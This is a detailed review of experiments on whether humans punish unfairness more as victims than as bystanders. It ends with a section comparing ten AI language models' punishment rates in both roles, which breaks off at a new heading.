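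The study also can't show that anger produces the usual gap, because the controls punished about equally in both roles (p = 0.70 for the difference). They showed no extra punishment as victims that calmness could have removed. With only 15 controls, however, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of ordinary size.

People who spend years in a retreat may have been unusually calm or forgiving before they began. McCall and colleagues note this, but they cite experiments in which even short compassion training changed how people treated victims of unfairness. However, meditation is meant to change people's concern for others as well as their anger, and the meditators spent more than the controls on compensating victims when they could. They might have punished less as victims because they felt more concern for the dictator, and their lower anger might have been a side effect.

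### What brain imaging adds

Brain scans might get around people's reluctance to describe their feelings. Civai and colleagues scanned participants during the Justice Game, in which a player steals chips from the participant or from a stranger. They compared participants' brain activity as victims and as bystanders, both when they saw how much the player had taken and when they decided what to do about it.

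Civai and colleagues found no difference between the roles of victim and bystander in how the brain responded to seeing an unfair division. When participants made their decision as the victim, they had more activity than as the bystander in the striatum, which is part of the brain's reward system, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in thinking about oneself. Civai and colleagues interpret this as a stronger emotional response. They also linked the choice of how much to spend to activity in the amygdala, which researchers often associate with negative emotion.

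This fits the idea that victims and bystanders recognize unfairness equally well but that victims feel more strongly about responding to it. However, none of these regions is active only when people are angry. As Crockett and colleagues point out, activity in the striatum may mean that people enjoy punishing or that they expect to benefit from it later, and the striatum sometimes responds to unpleasant events too. Civai and others measured skin conductance in another study. It is a simpler sign of arousal, but it can't distinguish anger from other strong feelings either.

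Combining brain-imaging studies has not shown whether anger explains the gap. *Brain responses to social punishment* (Zinchenko, 2019) pooled 17 articles with 383 participants and found consistent activity in several regions, including the right inferior frontal gyrus, which has been linked to empathy. But there were too few experiments to analyse victims' and bystanders' punishment separately. Even a much larger set of scans would show only which activity accompanies punishment, not whether people would have punished less if they had been less angry.

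### Changing how angry people are

The evidence that being the victim makes people angrier is fairly strong, because experimenters decided who the victim would be. In experiments by O'Mara and colleagues and by Pedersen and colleagues, the same kind of treatment made people angrier if they suffered it themselves. By contrast, most of the evidence that anger leads to punishment is correlational. Angrier people punished more in the games run by McCall and colleagues and by Jordan and colleagues.

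These correlations could arise even if anger does not increase punishment. People who take fairness more seriously may be both angrier and readier to punish. And because McCall and colleagues asked about anger after the games, participants who had punished heavily might have concluded that they must have been angry. But if participants are asked beforehand, stopping to rate their emotions may itself reduce how much they punish, as Jordan and colleagues suspected.

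Anger is hard to change on its own because whatever changes it tends to change people's judgement of the offence too. For example, *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* led 27 participants to feel empathy for someone who had split money 90–10. This lowered their average outrage from 6.30 to 4.94 but also raised their rating of how fair the split was from 1.15 to 2.16. If people then wanted less punishment, it could be because they were less angry or because they thought the offender had done less wrong.

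An experimenter could avoid this by making people angry about something unrelated, such as a rude remark before the game, and then comparing how much victims and bystanders punish the same theft. If anger causes the gap, angering bystanders should bring their punishment closer to that of victims who had not heard the remark, and calming victims should bring theirs closer to bystanders'. No experiment seems to have changed anger in both roles in this way and measured the effect on the gap.

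Crockett and colleagues' comparison of the trustee's decisions with the computer's is the best causal evidence available. It shows that a deliberate wrong makes victims punish more than bystanders even when punishment can't deter anyone and the payoffs are the same. Anger at being wronged is the most plausible reason, given how much angrier victims are. But the effect would be the same if victims calmly believed they had a special right to punish whoever wronged them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

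## When do human bystanders punish as much as victims, or more?

In most of the experiments where victims punished more than bystanders, victims had no way to recover their loss, and anyone who punished paid for it with their own money. Outside the laboratory, insurance may cover a theft, and a judge doesn't pay for the sentences she imposes. When experimenters changed these experimental conditions, the gap between victims and bystanders sometimes disappeared, and in one well-known study it reversed. The gap may also differ between societies and age groups. There is therefore no single figure for the human gap to compare an AI agent's with.

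### When victims can take compensation

In *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself*, FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2014) argued that a choice between punishing and doing nothing is too narrow to show what people want after unfair treatment. They changed the ultimatum game by giving the responder five ways to answer a proposed division of $10. The table shows the result of each option if the proposer offers $1, with the options defined as in Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), *Why we don't always punish*.

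| Option | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $9 | $1 |
| Punish | $1 | $1 |
| Split equally | $5 | $5 |
| Compensate | $9 | $9 |
| Reverse | $1 | $9 |

The compensate and reverse options both give the responder $9. They differ only in whether the proposer keeps $9 or drops to $1, so the responder can punish for free. The experimenters supply the extra money for compensation, which raises the total from $10 to $18.

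PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014), a news release from the researchers' university, reports that victims in the first experiments, with more than 100 people, were most likely to choose compensation, even when the proposer offered only $1. It also describes an experiment in which participants watched an offer to someone else and chose on that person's behalf, with no effect on their own earnings. After unfair offers, these bystanders chose the reverse option significantly more often than victims had chosen it for themselves.

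More than 500 people then played both roles. As victims they again preferred compensation, but when deciding for somebody else they preferred the "reverse" option. The same people made both decisions, so the difference can't be due to harsher people being assigned the bystander's role.

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion fits the victims' choices. Victims get $9 whether they take compensation or reverse the split, but compensation leaves them level with the proposer, while reversal puts them $8 ahead. Someone who dislikes being ahead will prefer compensation, and someone who cares only about their own money will be indifferent.

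The bystanders' choices are harder to explain this way. If they disliked inequality between the other two players, compensation would have removed it. If they envied both players for earning money, they should have chosen "punish", which leaves each player with only $1. Reversing the split makes more sense if they thought the proposer deserved to lose the money. They may also have believed the victim wanted this, since they were deciding on the victim's behalf. If so, they often misjudged victims. In the university's release on PsyPost, Jay Van Bavel, one of the researchers, said that third parties' decisions were at odds with what victims wanted.

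### Choosing punishment and paying for it

The bystanders in this game chose more severe outcomes than victims did, but they paid nothing for them, so the result is not a reversal in costly punishment. Free choices show whether people want the offender to lose money, but not how much they want it. For example, if a bystander would give up 1 point to see an offender fined and a victim would give up 10, both will punish when it is free, but only the victim will punish when the fee is 5.

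The victims' choices are more informative, because a victim who turns down free punishment probably wouldn't pay for it either. Many of the victims who pay to punish in other games might therefore lose interest in punishing if someone compensated them for their loss. Bystanders could still want punishment even then, though it is unclear how much they would pay for it.

In Stallen and colleagues' Justice Game, where punishment did cost money, victims spent more on it than bystanders did. (Heffner and FeldmanHall use the same name for the five-option game, which is a different game.) MDLinx's *This is your brain on injustice* reports that Stallen and colleagues' participants were more likely to pay for punishment than for compensation.

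Other bystanders have preferred compensation to punishment. *An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment* presents six experiments on this preference. In one, 201 people read about a man dividing $100 with a series of other players and imagined having $50 to spend as an observer of his next game. Each dollar they spent could add $3 to the other player's money or take $3 from the man's. Their money was imaginary, whereas Stallen and colleagues' participants spent chips they could exchange for real money. The offences also differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Still, bystanders do not always want the harshest response available, although FeldmanHall and colleagues' results might suggest that they do.

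### The reversal in larger samples

The reversal did not recur when researchers repeated the comparison with more people. *Group Membership On Perceived Fairness Transgressions* (Qu, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2017), a conference poster, reported three studies with 1,932 participants in total. The players divided $1, and participants could accept the split, reverse it or compensate the recipient.

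Qu and colleagues found no difference between how much victims and bystanders punished in their second study (482 participants) or their third (972). In their first study, 478 people punished more on their own behalf than on others', which is the usual pattern. In all three studies, participants chose compensation more often than punishment.

These were not exact replications. Qu and colleagues varied the recipient's race to see whether it affected bystanders' decisions, and in the last study they also tested the effect of scarce resources. Neither made a difference. For the second and third studies, they tested whether the difference between the roles changed with the unfairness of the offer (p = 0.75 and p = 0.26), which doesn't prove that people punished exactly equally in both roles. But the original effect seems to have been small. Heffner and FeldmanHall took its size to be 0.26 when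 they planned one of their own experiments.

The later samples should count for more than the original result because they are larger and FeldmanHall helped to collect them. Together, the studies suggest that the gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment is small or absent when punishment is free and victims can get full compensation, but they do not establish that bystanders are reliably harsher.

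### How much compensation it takes

Heffner and FeldmanHall varied the compensation to find out when victims stop wanting to punish. In their first experiment, 150 people recruited online responded to computer-generated divisions of $1. After a 90–10 split, for example, a participant might choose between reversing it and taking some compensation while the proposer kept 90 cents. The compensation could bring the participant's total to anything from 10 to 90 cents.

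Most participants reversed the split when they would otherwise have been left with only 10 cents. The share who reversed it fell by almost 50 percentage points as that amount rose to 90 cents, at which point reversing was no longer the more popular choice.

Much of this fall may have little to do with a desire to punish. Reversing the split always paid the victim 90 cents, so a victim who accepted 50 cents in compensation gave up 40 cents to spare the proposer. Victims who cared only about money would have reversed the split whenever the compensation was below 90 cents, and would have been indifferent at 90 cents. The choices at lower amounts therefore show how much victims would pay to avoid punishing, and few people would probably give up most of their money for that.

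A second set of choices removed this problem by paying the victim 90 cents either way. Victims could leave the proposer with 90 cents or reduce that to an amount between 10 and 80 cents. They generally chose not to reduce it, and the size of the available punishment made no significant difference. This is better evidence that victims who have recovered their loss have little wish to punish.

Heffner and FeldmanHall report a similar pattern when participants made all of these choices for another person. Bystanders could not have been protecting their own earnings, so their preference for reversing the split when compensation was low suggests that they wanted to help the victim. Bystanders cannot act on this motive in the standard bystander game, because punishment there does nothing for the victim.

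Victims were less forgiving in the second experiment, where 200 people used sliders to set both players' payoffs separately. They could have given themselves the maximum without reducing the proposer's share, but on average they left the proposer with about 50 cents, whether the original offer was mildly or highly unfair. A proposer who had tried to keep 90 cents therefore lost about 40.

Heffner and FeldmanHall describe this as a form of minimal punishment because victims could have taken everything, but it is a substantial fine, and the victims gained nothing from it. They may have seen 50 cents as the proposer's fair share. On average across all offers, victims took about 28 cents from proposers and added about 34 cents to their own payoffs. Compensation rose faster than punishment as offers became more unfair. When victims could choose any amount, they therefore punished more than their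 choices in the first experiment would suggest.

Heffner and FeldmanHall's third experiment used crimes instead of unfair offers. They wrote 29 short descriptions based on an FBI handbook, ranging from disorderly conduct to murder. Of the 271 participants, 134 imagined being the victim and the others imagined watching. Victims wanted more compensation and more punishment for crimes they considered more serious, but their desire for punishment rose faster. For the worst crimes, they wanted more punishment than compensation. Bystanders showed a similar pattern. Compensation may therefore replace punishment only when the offence is fairly minor or when money can repair the harm.

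Victims may also hold back because punishing makes them look vindictive. In the fourth experiment, 200 people chose partners for a trust game based on how those partners had responded to unfair offers. Partners who had punished were less popular if they had been victims than if they had been bystanders. Partners who had accepted an unfair offer were chosen 73% of the time if they were victims, but 45% if they had accepted it on someone else's behalf. People who have learned to expect these reactions might be more forgiving as victims even in an anonymous game. Heffner and FeldmanHall did not test whether concern for reputation caused the choices in their other experiments.

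### Punishing with the victim's money

Bystanders may also punish as much as victims when someone else pays for the punishment. In *Are irrational reactions to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?*, Civai, Corradi-Dell’Acqua and colleagues (2010) asked 34 Italian volunteers to respond to ultimatum offers of €1 to €5 out of €10. Participants decided sometimes for themselves and sometimes for the next participant. If they rejected an offer to the next participant, that person got nothing, while their own earnings stayed the same.

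Participants rejected 35.7% of offers to themselves and 38.1% of offers to the other person, not a significant difference. They also turned down 2.6% of gifts to themselves and 8.8% of gifts to someone else when the computer gave €1 to €5 and there was no unfair proposer to punish. Subtracting these gift refusals from the rejected offers leaves 33.1% for victims and 29.3% for bystanders, so at least some of the rejections on another's behalf may have been carelessness with another person's money. With only 34 participants, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest difference in either direction.

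The researchers also measured skin conductance as a sign of emotional arousal. They analysed the responses to €1 offers, adjusting for how strongly each person usually reacts.

| Participant's decision on a €1 offer | Average response when deciding for oneself | Average response when deciding for another |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| Accept | 0.04 | −0.04 |

Only people who were about to reject an offer to themselves showed clear arousal, measured by skin conductance. Afterwards, however, participants reported negative emotions about €1 offers both as victims and as bystanders, though these were stronger when the offer was to themselves.

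Civai and colleagues concluded that negative emotion can't be the only reason people reject unfair offers. This is a problem for the simplest version of the anger account, in which stronger anger always produces more punishment. But participants who rejected a €1 offer gave up €1 of their own money as victims and €1 of somebody else's in the other role. Anger could have made them more willing to reject offers as victims, and the cost could have cancelled out that effect.

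Civai (2013), in *Rejecting unfairness*, later proposed that people reject unequal divisions unless they have a reason not to. An equal split is easy to understand and defend, so people may use it as a rule of thumb. Such a rule would lead victims and bystanders to reject unequal divisions equally often, even if one group felt more emotion than the other. It would not explain why victims spend more than bystanders when both have to pay the same fee.

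### Bystanders who avoid the decision

Most games require bystanders to decide whether to punish, but people outside the laboratory can often avoid the decision. Kriss, Weber and Xiao (2015), in *Turning a blind eye, but not the other cheek*, tested whether people use excuses to avoid costly punishment, as they do with other costly good deeds. Bystanders said they would prefer to punish, but they avoided the opportunity when taking it would not reveal that preference. Victims sought out the chance to punish.

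A passer-by who sees a driver dent a parked car might behave the same way. If a police officer asks for a statement, refusing would make the passer-by look indifferent, so he gives one. If he can leave before the officer arrives, nobody will know whether he was unwilling to help or just in a hurry. The car's owner is more likely to look for the officer.

Kriss and colleagues call bystanders reluctant punishers and victims resolute ones. If they are right, a game that makes bystanders decide whether to punish makes the gap in punishment between them and victims look smaller than it would be where people can avoid deciding. The strategy method could have the same effect because it requires bystanders to answer. The results also fit Pedersen and colleagues' finding that few bystanders punish a thief when they have other uses for their money. But a bystander who looks for an excuse not to punish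 may still believe that the offender deserves punishment, and may just not care enough to pay for it.

### Differences between societies

Most of the direct comparisons come from Europe and the United States. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich and colleagues (2006) studied 1,762 adults from 15 populations, ranging from foragers to city workers. Some played the ultimatum game, and others played a dictator game in which a bystander could punish. People in every population punished more as the division became more unequal, but the amount of punishment varied widely across populations. Gummerum, López-Pérez and colleagues write in *When Punishment is Emotion-Driven* that cultural background changes the link between unfairness and punishment but does not eliminate it.

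Frank Marlowe and colleagues found in *The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation* (2011) that people in large societies were more willing to punish as bystanders than as victims, while the reverse was true in small societies. Victims' punishment was no less common in small societies than in large ones. Marlowe and colleagues argue that anger at being harmed is more universal than punishment on behalf of strangers, which is found mostly in large, complex societies that have to solve many problems collectively.

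However, punishing cost different amounts in the two games. A bystander could pay a tenth of the money being divided to take three tenths from the dictator. A victim who turned down a tenth of the money gave up the same amount but took nine tenths from the proposer. A victim who turned down four tenths gave up four times as much as a bystander would have paid to punish the same division. Bystanders could therefore have punished moderately unfair divisions more often simply because it cost them less.

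Victims and bystanders paid different fees to punish, but each role's fees were the same in every society, so they don't explain why small and large societies differed. They do make it doubtful that bystanders in large societies would still punish more than victims if both paid the same. When Fehr and Fischbacher used equal fees with students in Zurich, who live in a large society, victims punished more. The cross-cultural evidence is stronger on how much bystanders' punishment varies between societies than on whether victims or bystanders punish more.

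### Children, adolescents and chimpanzees

Gummerum and colleagues cite evidence that six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish unequal sharing between other people, and that older children and adolescents punish more readily as bystanders than adults do. As victims, primary-school children also reject unequal offers more often than older adolescents and students do. Punishment in both roles therefore seems to decline towards adulthood, but it is unclear whether the gap between them grows or shrinks.

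In two experiments, Gummerum and colleagues measured how children of about nine, adolescents and adults responded to seven divisions of 10 points. The first put 117 people in the victim's role, and the second put 119 in the bystander's. Unfairness strongly affected punishment at every age and in both roles. How emotion influenced punishment depended on age and on whether the punisher was the victim. The researchers suggest that negative emotions motivate bystanders mainly when they take the victim's perspective, an ability that develops between childhood and adolescence. Victims punished by rejecting an ultimatum offer, as in the cross-cultural research, so comparing the roles requires the same caution.

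Children and adults also differ in what they punish. Michaela Gummerum and Maria Chu (2014), in *Outcomes and intentions in children's, adolescents', and adults' second- and third-party punishment behavior*, tested 443 people, including 8-, 12- and 15-year-olds. The proposer sometimes had a fairer alternative and sometimes did not, so an unfair offer did not always show bad intentions. Eight-year-olds punished according to the outcome, both as victims and as bystanders, while adults also considered intentions in both roles. Adolescents considered intentions only when they were victims. When the proposer had no fairer option, an adolescent might therefore excuse an unfair offer to himself but punish the same offer to a stranger.

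Regan Bernhard, Justin Martin and Felix Warneken (2020) concluded in *Why do children punish?* that children care more about fair outcomes than about intentions, whether they are victims or bystanders. A child who punishes equally in both roles may therefore be responding to the unequal outcome without judging whether anybody did wrong.

The difference between victims and bystanders is much starker in chimpanzees. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl and colleagues gave captive chimpanzees a chance to punish another chimpanzee that had stolen food. Dominant chimpanzees retaliated when the food was theirs but did not punish thefts from others, even when the victim was a relative. Riedl and colleagues suggest that third-party punishment may have evolved in humans after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. This would fit the idea that retaliation is older than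 punishment on behalf of others, although the experiment may not show everything that chimpanzees do in the wild.

### Conditions that change the gap

The table lists the conditions that seem to change the gap between how much human victims and bystanders punish, including two from earlier experiments. The effects are less certain where the evidence comes from comparing different games, not from studies that varied the condition directly.

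| Condition | Apparent effect on the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment is free and victims can get full compensation | Reversed in the original study, but missing or in the usual direction in larger samples | FeldmanHall and colleagues; Qu and colleagues |
| The victim bears the cost of the bystander's punishment | Missing | Civai and colleagues (2010) |
| Groups can punish each other's members | Nearly closed | Carpenter and Matthews |
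| People live in a large society | Reversed, but victims and bystanders faced different fees | Marlowe and colleagues |
| Bystanders have an excuse to avoid the decision | Wider | Kriss and colleagues |
| People can give money as well as punish | Probably wider | Pedersen and colleagues |

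## Do people respond differently when a bystander punishes instead of the victim?

Bystanders usually punish less than victims, but the same punishment may have a different effect when it comes from a bystander. Researchers treat punishment by bystanders as better evidence of a norm because bystanders have nothing to retaliate for. People who hear about the punishment may reason the same way. If so, a bystander's fine could discourage selfishness even among people who face no threat of punishment.

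### People who learn about the punishment

Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, tested this with students in China. In their first experiment, 122 students read that a dictator had given a recipient only 20 of 100 points, and that someone had sent the dictator a message calling them selfish. Half read that the recipient had sent the message, and half that a bystander had. In the second experiment, 120 students read about a game in which a dictator could keep 8 yuan out of 10. They learned either that most recipients or that most bystanders had paid 1 yuan to take 3 yuan from a dictator who kept 8.

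The students then guessed how much others would give in a similar game and what others would think was the right amount. Finally, they chose how much to give, knowing nobody could punish them.

| Average amount | After a victim punished | After a bystander punished | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (100 points): others would give | 25.6 | 29.3 | 0.50 |
| Others would think right | 28.0 | 31.9 | 0.47 |
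| Participants gave | 31.5 | 37.1 | 0.42 |
| Second experiment (10 lottery tickets): others would give | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.42 |
| Others would think right | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| Participants gave | 4.1 | 4.6 | 0.39 |

Students who had read about a bystander's punishment thought unfair sharing was less common and less acceptable, and they gave more themselves. All six differences were statistically significant, but the samples were small, so the true effect on giving in both experiments could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.8.

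Chen and colleagues explain the results by the motives people assume. A victim may just want revenge or protection, whereas a bystander with nothing to gain probably disapproves of the act and wouldn't do it either. On this account, a bystander's punishment should lose its advantage once people suspect that the bystander benefits from it.

The experiments don't test this directly, because Chen and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought the punishers' motives were. The second experiment's result also has a simpler explanation. People expect victims to retaliate, so learning that most bystanders paid to punish is stronger evidence that the act was bad, whatever the bystanders' reasons. Since every participant read about some punishment, the results can't show whether bystanders' punishment made people more generous or victims' punishment made them less so.

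Students who expected others to give more gave more themselves, but their guesses about what others approved of made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that bystanders' punishment works mainly by changing beliefs about what people usually do. But generous people may simply expect others to be generous too. Chen and colleagues also note that when punishment is a real threat, victims may still deter selfishness better than bystanders because they punish more.

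### The offender's view

Offenders seem to care less about who punishes them. Twardawski and colleagues asked 174 people who had stolen points and been caught why they thought the punisher had acted. The victim had punished 96 of them, and a bystander had punished the other 78. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more strongly offenders believed in each motive when the punisher was a bystander rather than the victim, and when the punishment was one standard deviation harsher. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

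| Motive that offenders saw | Bystander instead of victim | Harsher punishment |
|---|---|---|
| To improve relations or help the group | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| To make the offender suffer | −0.01 | 0.64* |
| To regain power or self-esteem | −0.01 | 0.44* |
| To improve the punisher's reputation | 0.45* | 0.00 |

Offenders' views of a punisher's motives depended more on how severe the punishment was than on whether it came from the victim or a bystander. Offenders who lost more points were much more likely to think that the punisher wanted to hurt them, regardless of the punisher's role. They didn't see bystanders as significantly more public-spirited than victims, although a moderate difference is still possible with this sample. The one clear difference was that they more often suspected bystanders of wanting to look good. This is odd because the players were anonymous, so a bystander had no reputation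 to gain.

These results fit badly with the idea that people see bystanders as disinterested. An unplanned analysis by Twardawski and colleagues fits even worse. For the same theft and equally severe punishment, offenders punished by a bystander felt worse and then gave less to an unrelated person than those punished by the victim. The difference in generosity was 0.40 standard deviations, about as large as the effect Chen and colleagues found in the opposite direction.

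Unplanned results are more likely to be due to chance, so this one needs replicating. If it is replicated, a bystander's punishment may teach a norm to everyone except the person punished. Chen and colleagues' participants had done nothing wrong and could consider the case calmly, whereas an offender who has just lost money has a reason to doubt the punisher's motives.

### Which punishers people like and trust

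People also judge the punishers, and they usually judge victims who punish more harshly than bystanders who do. In Heffner and FeldmanHall's partner-choice experiment, participants strongly preferred punishers who had been bystanders to those who had been victims (an effect size of 0.98). But the most popular partners in both roles were those who had mostly chosen compensation, who were chosen in about 80% of comparisons as victims and 82% as bystanders.

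The advantage of bystanders who punished also depended on what participants needed from a partner. When participants were choosing someone to divide money with them, they wanted generosity and were less keen on bystanders who had reduced both players to the smaller share. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* likewise reports that people preferred helpful bystanders to punitive ones. Bystanders spent more on helping than on punishing, and being watched increased spending on help more than spending on punishment.

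In their last experiment, Heffner and FeldmanHall asked 189 people to rate someone's moral character on a scale from −50 to 50. Each participant read one version of a story about a shoplifter, in which either the store owner or a judge did or did not impose a fine. The averages below follow from the published regression.

| | Imposed a fine | Did not impose a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Store owner (victim) | −1 | 29 |
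| Judge (bystander) | 32 | 5 |

Participants admired the judge for punishing and the owner for showing mercy. However, unlike an ordinary bystander, a judge has the authority, and often the duty, to punish. Participants may have thought that the owner had no right to punish and that the judge was neglecting her job if she was lenient. The result may therefore depend more on who has the right to punish than on who has something to gain.

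Mifune, Li and Okuda (2020), in *The Evaluation of Second- and Third-Party Punishers*, provide further evidence that being uninvolved isn't enough. They asked 107 Japanese students to rate punishers and non-punishers in two imagined games. The students rated punishers higher than non-punishers when a bystander could punish a selfish dictator, but lower when a group member could punish another for not contributing to a common pot.

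In a second study with 127 students, punishers who had taken no part in the common-pot game fared just as badly, compared with non-punishers, as the group member who had lost money. These bystanders had lost nothing, so the students can't have marked them down for taking revenge. Mifune and colleagues suggest that people may see punishment as less legitimate in the common-pot game, perhaps because they interpret a failure to contribute differently from a refusal to share.

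### Bystanders who profit from punishing

Researchers can also test the explanation by letting bystanders profit from punishing. *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (Xiao, 2013) found in an experiment that people no longer took punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm if they knew the enforcer could profit from punishing. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) examined how this profit affects sharing.

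In their first experiment, 950 dictators in the United States chose between keeping $20 and splitting it equally. Some faced a bystander who could take $5 or $10 from them whether or not they shared, and some of these dictators knew that the bystander would earn a bonus for doing so. Judging from recipients' average earnings, 58% of dictators shared when there was no bystander, 59% when the bystander was unpaid and 49% when the bystander was paid. Paying the bystander therefore reduced sharing, but adding an unpaid bystander did not increase it.

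In the second experiment, 668 people played 12 rounds in real time. In some rounds, bystanders earned 5 cents each time they punished, and in others they earned nothing for it. Payment made them punish selfish dictators more often (72% of the time instead of 51%), but also fair ones (23% instead of 8%). At these rates, and with a $10 fine, keeping everything would earn a dictator $5.70 more than sharing if the bystander was unpaid, and $5.10 more if the bystander was paid. Dictators shared less when bystanders were paid, even though selfishness was then slightly less profitable. The drop began in the first round with a paid bystander, before anyone had experienced punishment.

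Alam and Rai offer two reasons. Dictators may fear that a paid bystander will fine them even if they share, or they may infer that everyone in the game is supposed to look after themselves. Only the second reason concerns what people learn about norms from punishment.

Two further experiments help to separate these reasons, though not completely. In one, with 994 dictators, a program always fined selfish choices and never fair ones, so dictators had $10 left whichever they chose. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but the difference in sharing between dictators facing paid and unpaid punishers did not shrink. If dictators were only afraid of unfair fines, some of that fear should have worn off. In the other, with 1,011 dictators, some knew that the bystander could fine only those who kept everything. Among these dictators, paying the bystander did not reduce sharing. The rule removed the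 risk of an unfair fine, but it also made the norm obvious.

In a separate survey of 403 people who imagined the game, 72% thought its purpose was to maximize earnings when the punisher was paid, and 53% did when the punisher was unpaid. Trust in the punisher hardly differed between the two cases. These results support the explanation about norms, at least for people not facing a fine themselves.

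People don't seem to expect these effects. When Alam and Rai let 399 recipients choose the conditions they thought would earn them the most, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Recipients who chose a paid punisher could expect to earn $4.87, about a dollar less than with no punisher.

### Punishing for oneself or for someone else

None of Alam and Rai's punishers were victims, so their results show only that profit can undermine a bystander's punishment. *Norm-Signalling Punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022), a working paper that later appeared as *The motive matters* (2024), comes closer to comparing victims with bystanders. In groups of three, one player chose between a project that paid everyone £8 and a selfish one that paid £12 to that player and one other but only £6 to the third. Before the choice, another player could attach a £2 fine to the selfish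 project, to be paid by each of the two players who gained from it. The fine was too small to make the selfish project unprofitable for them.

In one version, the player who stood to lose from the selfish project could impose the fine. In the other, a different player could impose it, and that player would have to pay the fine too. The table shows how often players chose the project that paid everyone equally.

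| Whom the fine protects | Without the fine | With the fine |
|---|---|---|
| The punisher | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Someone else | 38.5% | 55.4% |

The fine worked only when it protected someone other than the punisher. It also changed what people thought of the selfish project. Participants who had not yet learned their role rated how appropriate each project was on a five-point scale and guessed how others had rated them. A fine that protected the punisher reduced the gap they expected between others' ratings of the two projects by 1.14 points, while a fine that protected someone else increased it by 0.30. A victim's punishment can therefore weaken a norm, not just fail to strengthen it, a possibility that Chen and colleagues' experiments left open.

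However, about half of the difference in behaviour comes from the choices people made without a fine. Players treated the potential victim better when that person could have imposed a fine but hadn't. They may have been rewarding leniency, which would fit Heffner and FeldmanHall's finding that people admire merciful victims.

The design also differs from ordinary punishment by victims and bystanders. Players knew about the fine in advance, so a potential victim could use it to protect their own earnings, which a victim who punishes after a one-shot offence cannot do. The other punisher stood to benefit from the project and gave up money by discouraging it, so they were not a neutral bystander. The experiment therefore compares self-interested punishers with self-sacrificing ones, and a bystander with nothing at stake would probably fall somewhere in between.

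Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, suggest why having nothing to gain may be neither necessary nor sufficient. In their account, people who see a punishment work out together how wrong the act was and what the punisher wanted, and each conclusion depends on the other. They tested this with stories about authorities in imaginary societies who punished unfamiliar acts. Among 358 participants, punishment had nearly twice as much effect on how wrong an act seemed when the authority was described as caring about justice as when it was described as caring little.

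An authority's personal interests mattered because they made its decision more or less surprising. Participants learned more about the wrongness of an act when the authority punished an ally than when it punished a competitor. A biased punisher can therefore still convince people if the bias favours the offender. Whether the authority gained from punishing did not affect how wrong the act seemed, but participants in that experiment already had good information about its wrongness and so had little to learn from the punishment.

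People who disagree about an act may still disagree after seeing it punished. In a final experiment, participants read about an authority who harshly punished the same act on four consecutive days. Those who had first read that the act was harmless still rated it about two points less wrong, on a seven-point scale, than those who had first read that it was harmful. The participants who had read that it was harmless had also come to see the authority as less just.

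## Do AI agents show the gap?

People usually punish more as victims than as bystanders, but AI language models may not. Only one experiment seems to have put the same models in both roles, and none of its ten models punished more often as the victim. Li and Shirado designed it to test whether reasoning makes models less cooperative, not to compare the roles, and they used a different offence for each role.

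### Ten models in both roles

Li and Shirado tested a pair of models from each of five developers, one that answers directly and a reasoning model that first works through the problem in writing. For Claude and Qwen, the pair is a single model with "extended thinking" switched off or on. Each model played each game in 100 independent trials. As the victim, it had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing, and as the bystander, it had seen one participant take points from another. In both games it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

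The table shows how many times out of 100 each model punished. The p-values come from applying a standard test for the difference between two proportions to Li and Shirado's published counts. Their paper doesn't include these p-values because it compares reasoning models with the others but does not compare the roles.

| Model | As victim | As bystander | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
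| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | below 0.001 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 | 100 | no difference |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 | below 0.001 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 92 | 97 | 0.12 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet with extended thinking | 74 | 100 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96 | 100 | 0.04 |
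| Qwen3-30B with extended thinking | 57 | 59 | 0.77 |

The gap is clearly reversed in four models: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking. Qwen3-30B without extended thinking is borderline. Its p-value is just below 0.05, but an exact test gives 0.12 and is more reliable when one of the counts is this close to 100. The other five models show no detectable difference.

On average, the ten models punished in 68% of trials as victims and 89% as bystanders. Two-thirds of this difference comes from OpenAI's two models, GPT-4o and o1. The other eight averaged 83% as victims and 92% as bystanders, so a typical model in this experiment usually punished in both roles, and slightly more often as a bystander.

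For the five models with no detectable difference, the data don't rule out a small gap in the usual direction. Qwen3-30B with extended thinking might punish up to 12 percentage points more often as a victim than as a bystander. The data do rule out, for all five models, a gap of 17 percentage points, which Pedersen and colleagues found between human victims and bystanders of a theft. Gemini-2.0-Flash punished every time in both roles, but it might have shown a gap if it had to give up more than 6 points to punish.

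The size of the punishment was fixed, so the experiment also couldn't detect a gap in severity. Among the human cooperators in Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, the gap was in severity, so the lack of a gap in frequency doesn't necessarily mean that models differ from people.

The 100 trials are repeated answers from one model to one prompt (the text that describes the game), not answers from 100 participants. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. The p-values show that GPT-4o responds differently to these two prompts, but not how it would respond to the same games described in other words. Li and Shirado also warn that models may favour an answer because of its position in the list. Punishing was always Option A, so a preference for the first option could have pushed both rates towards 100% and hidden a gap.

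### What reasoning changed

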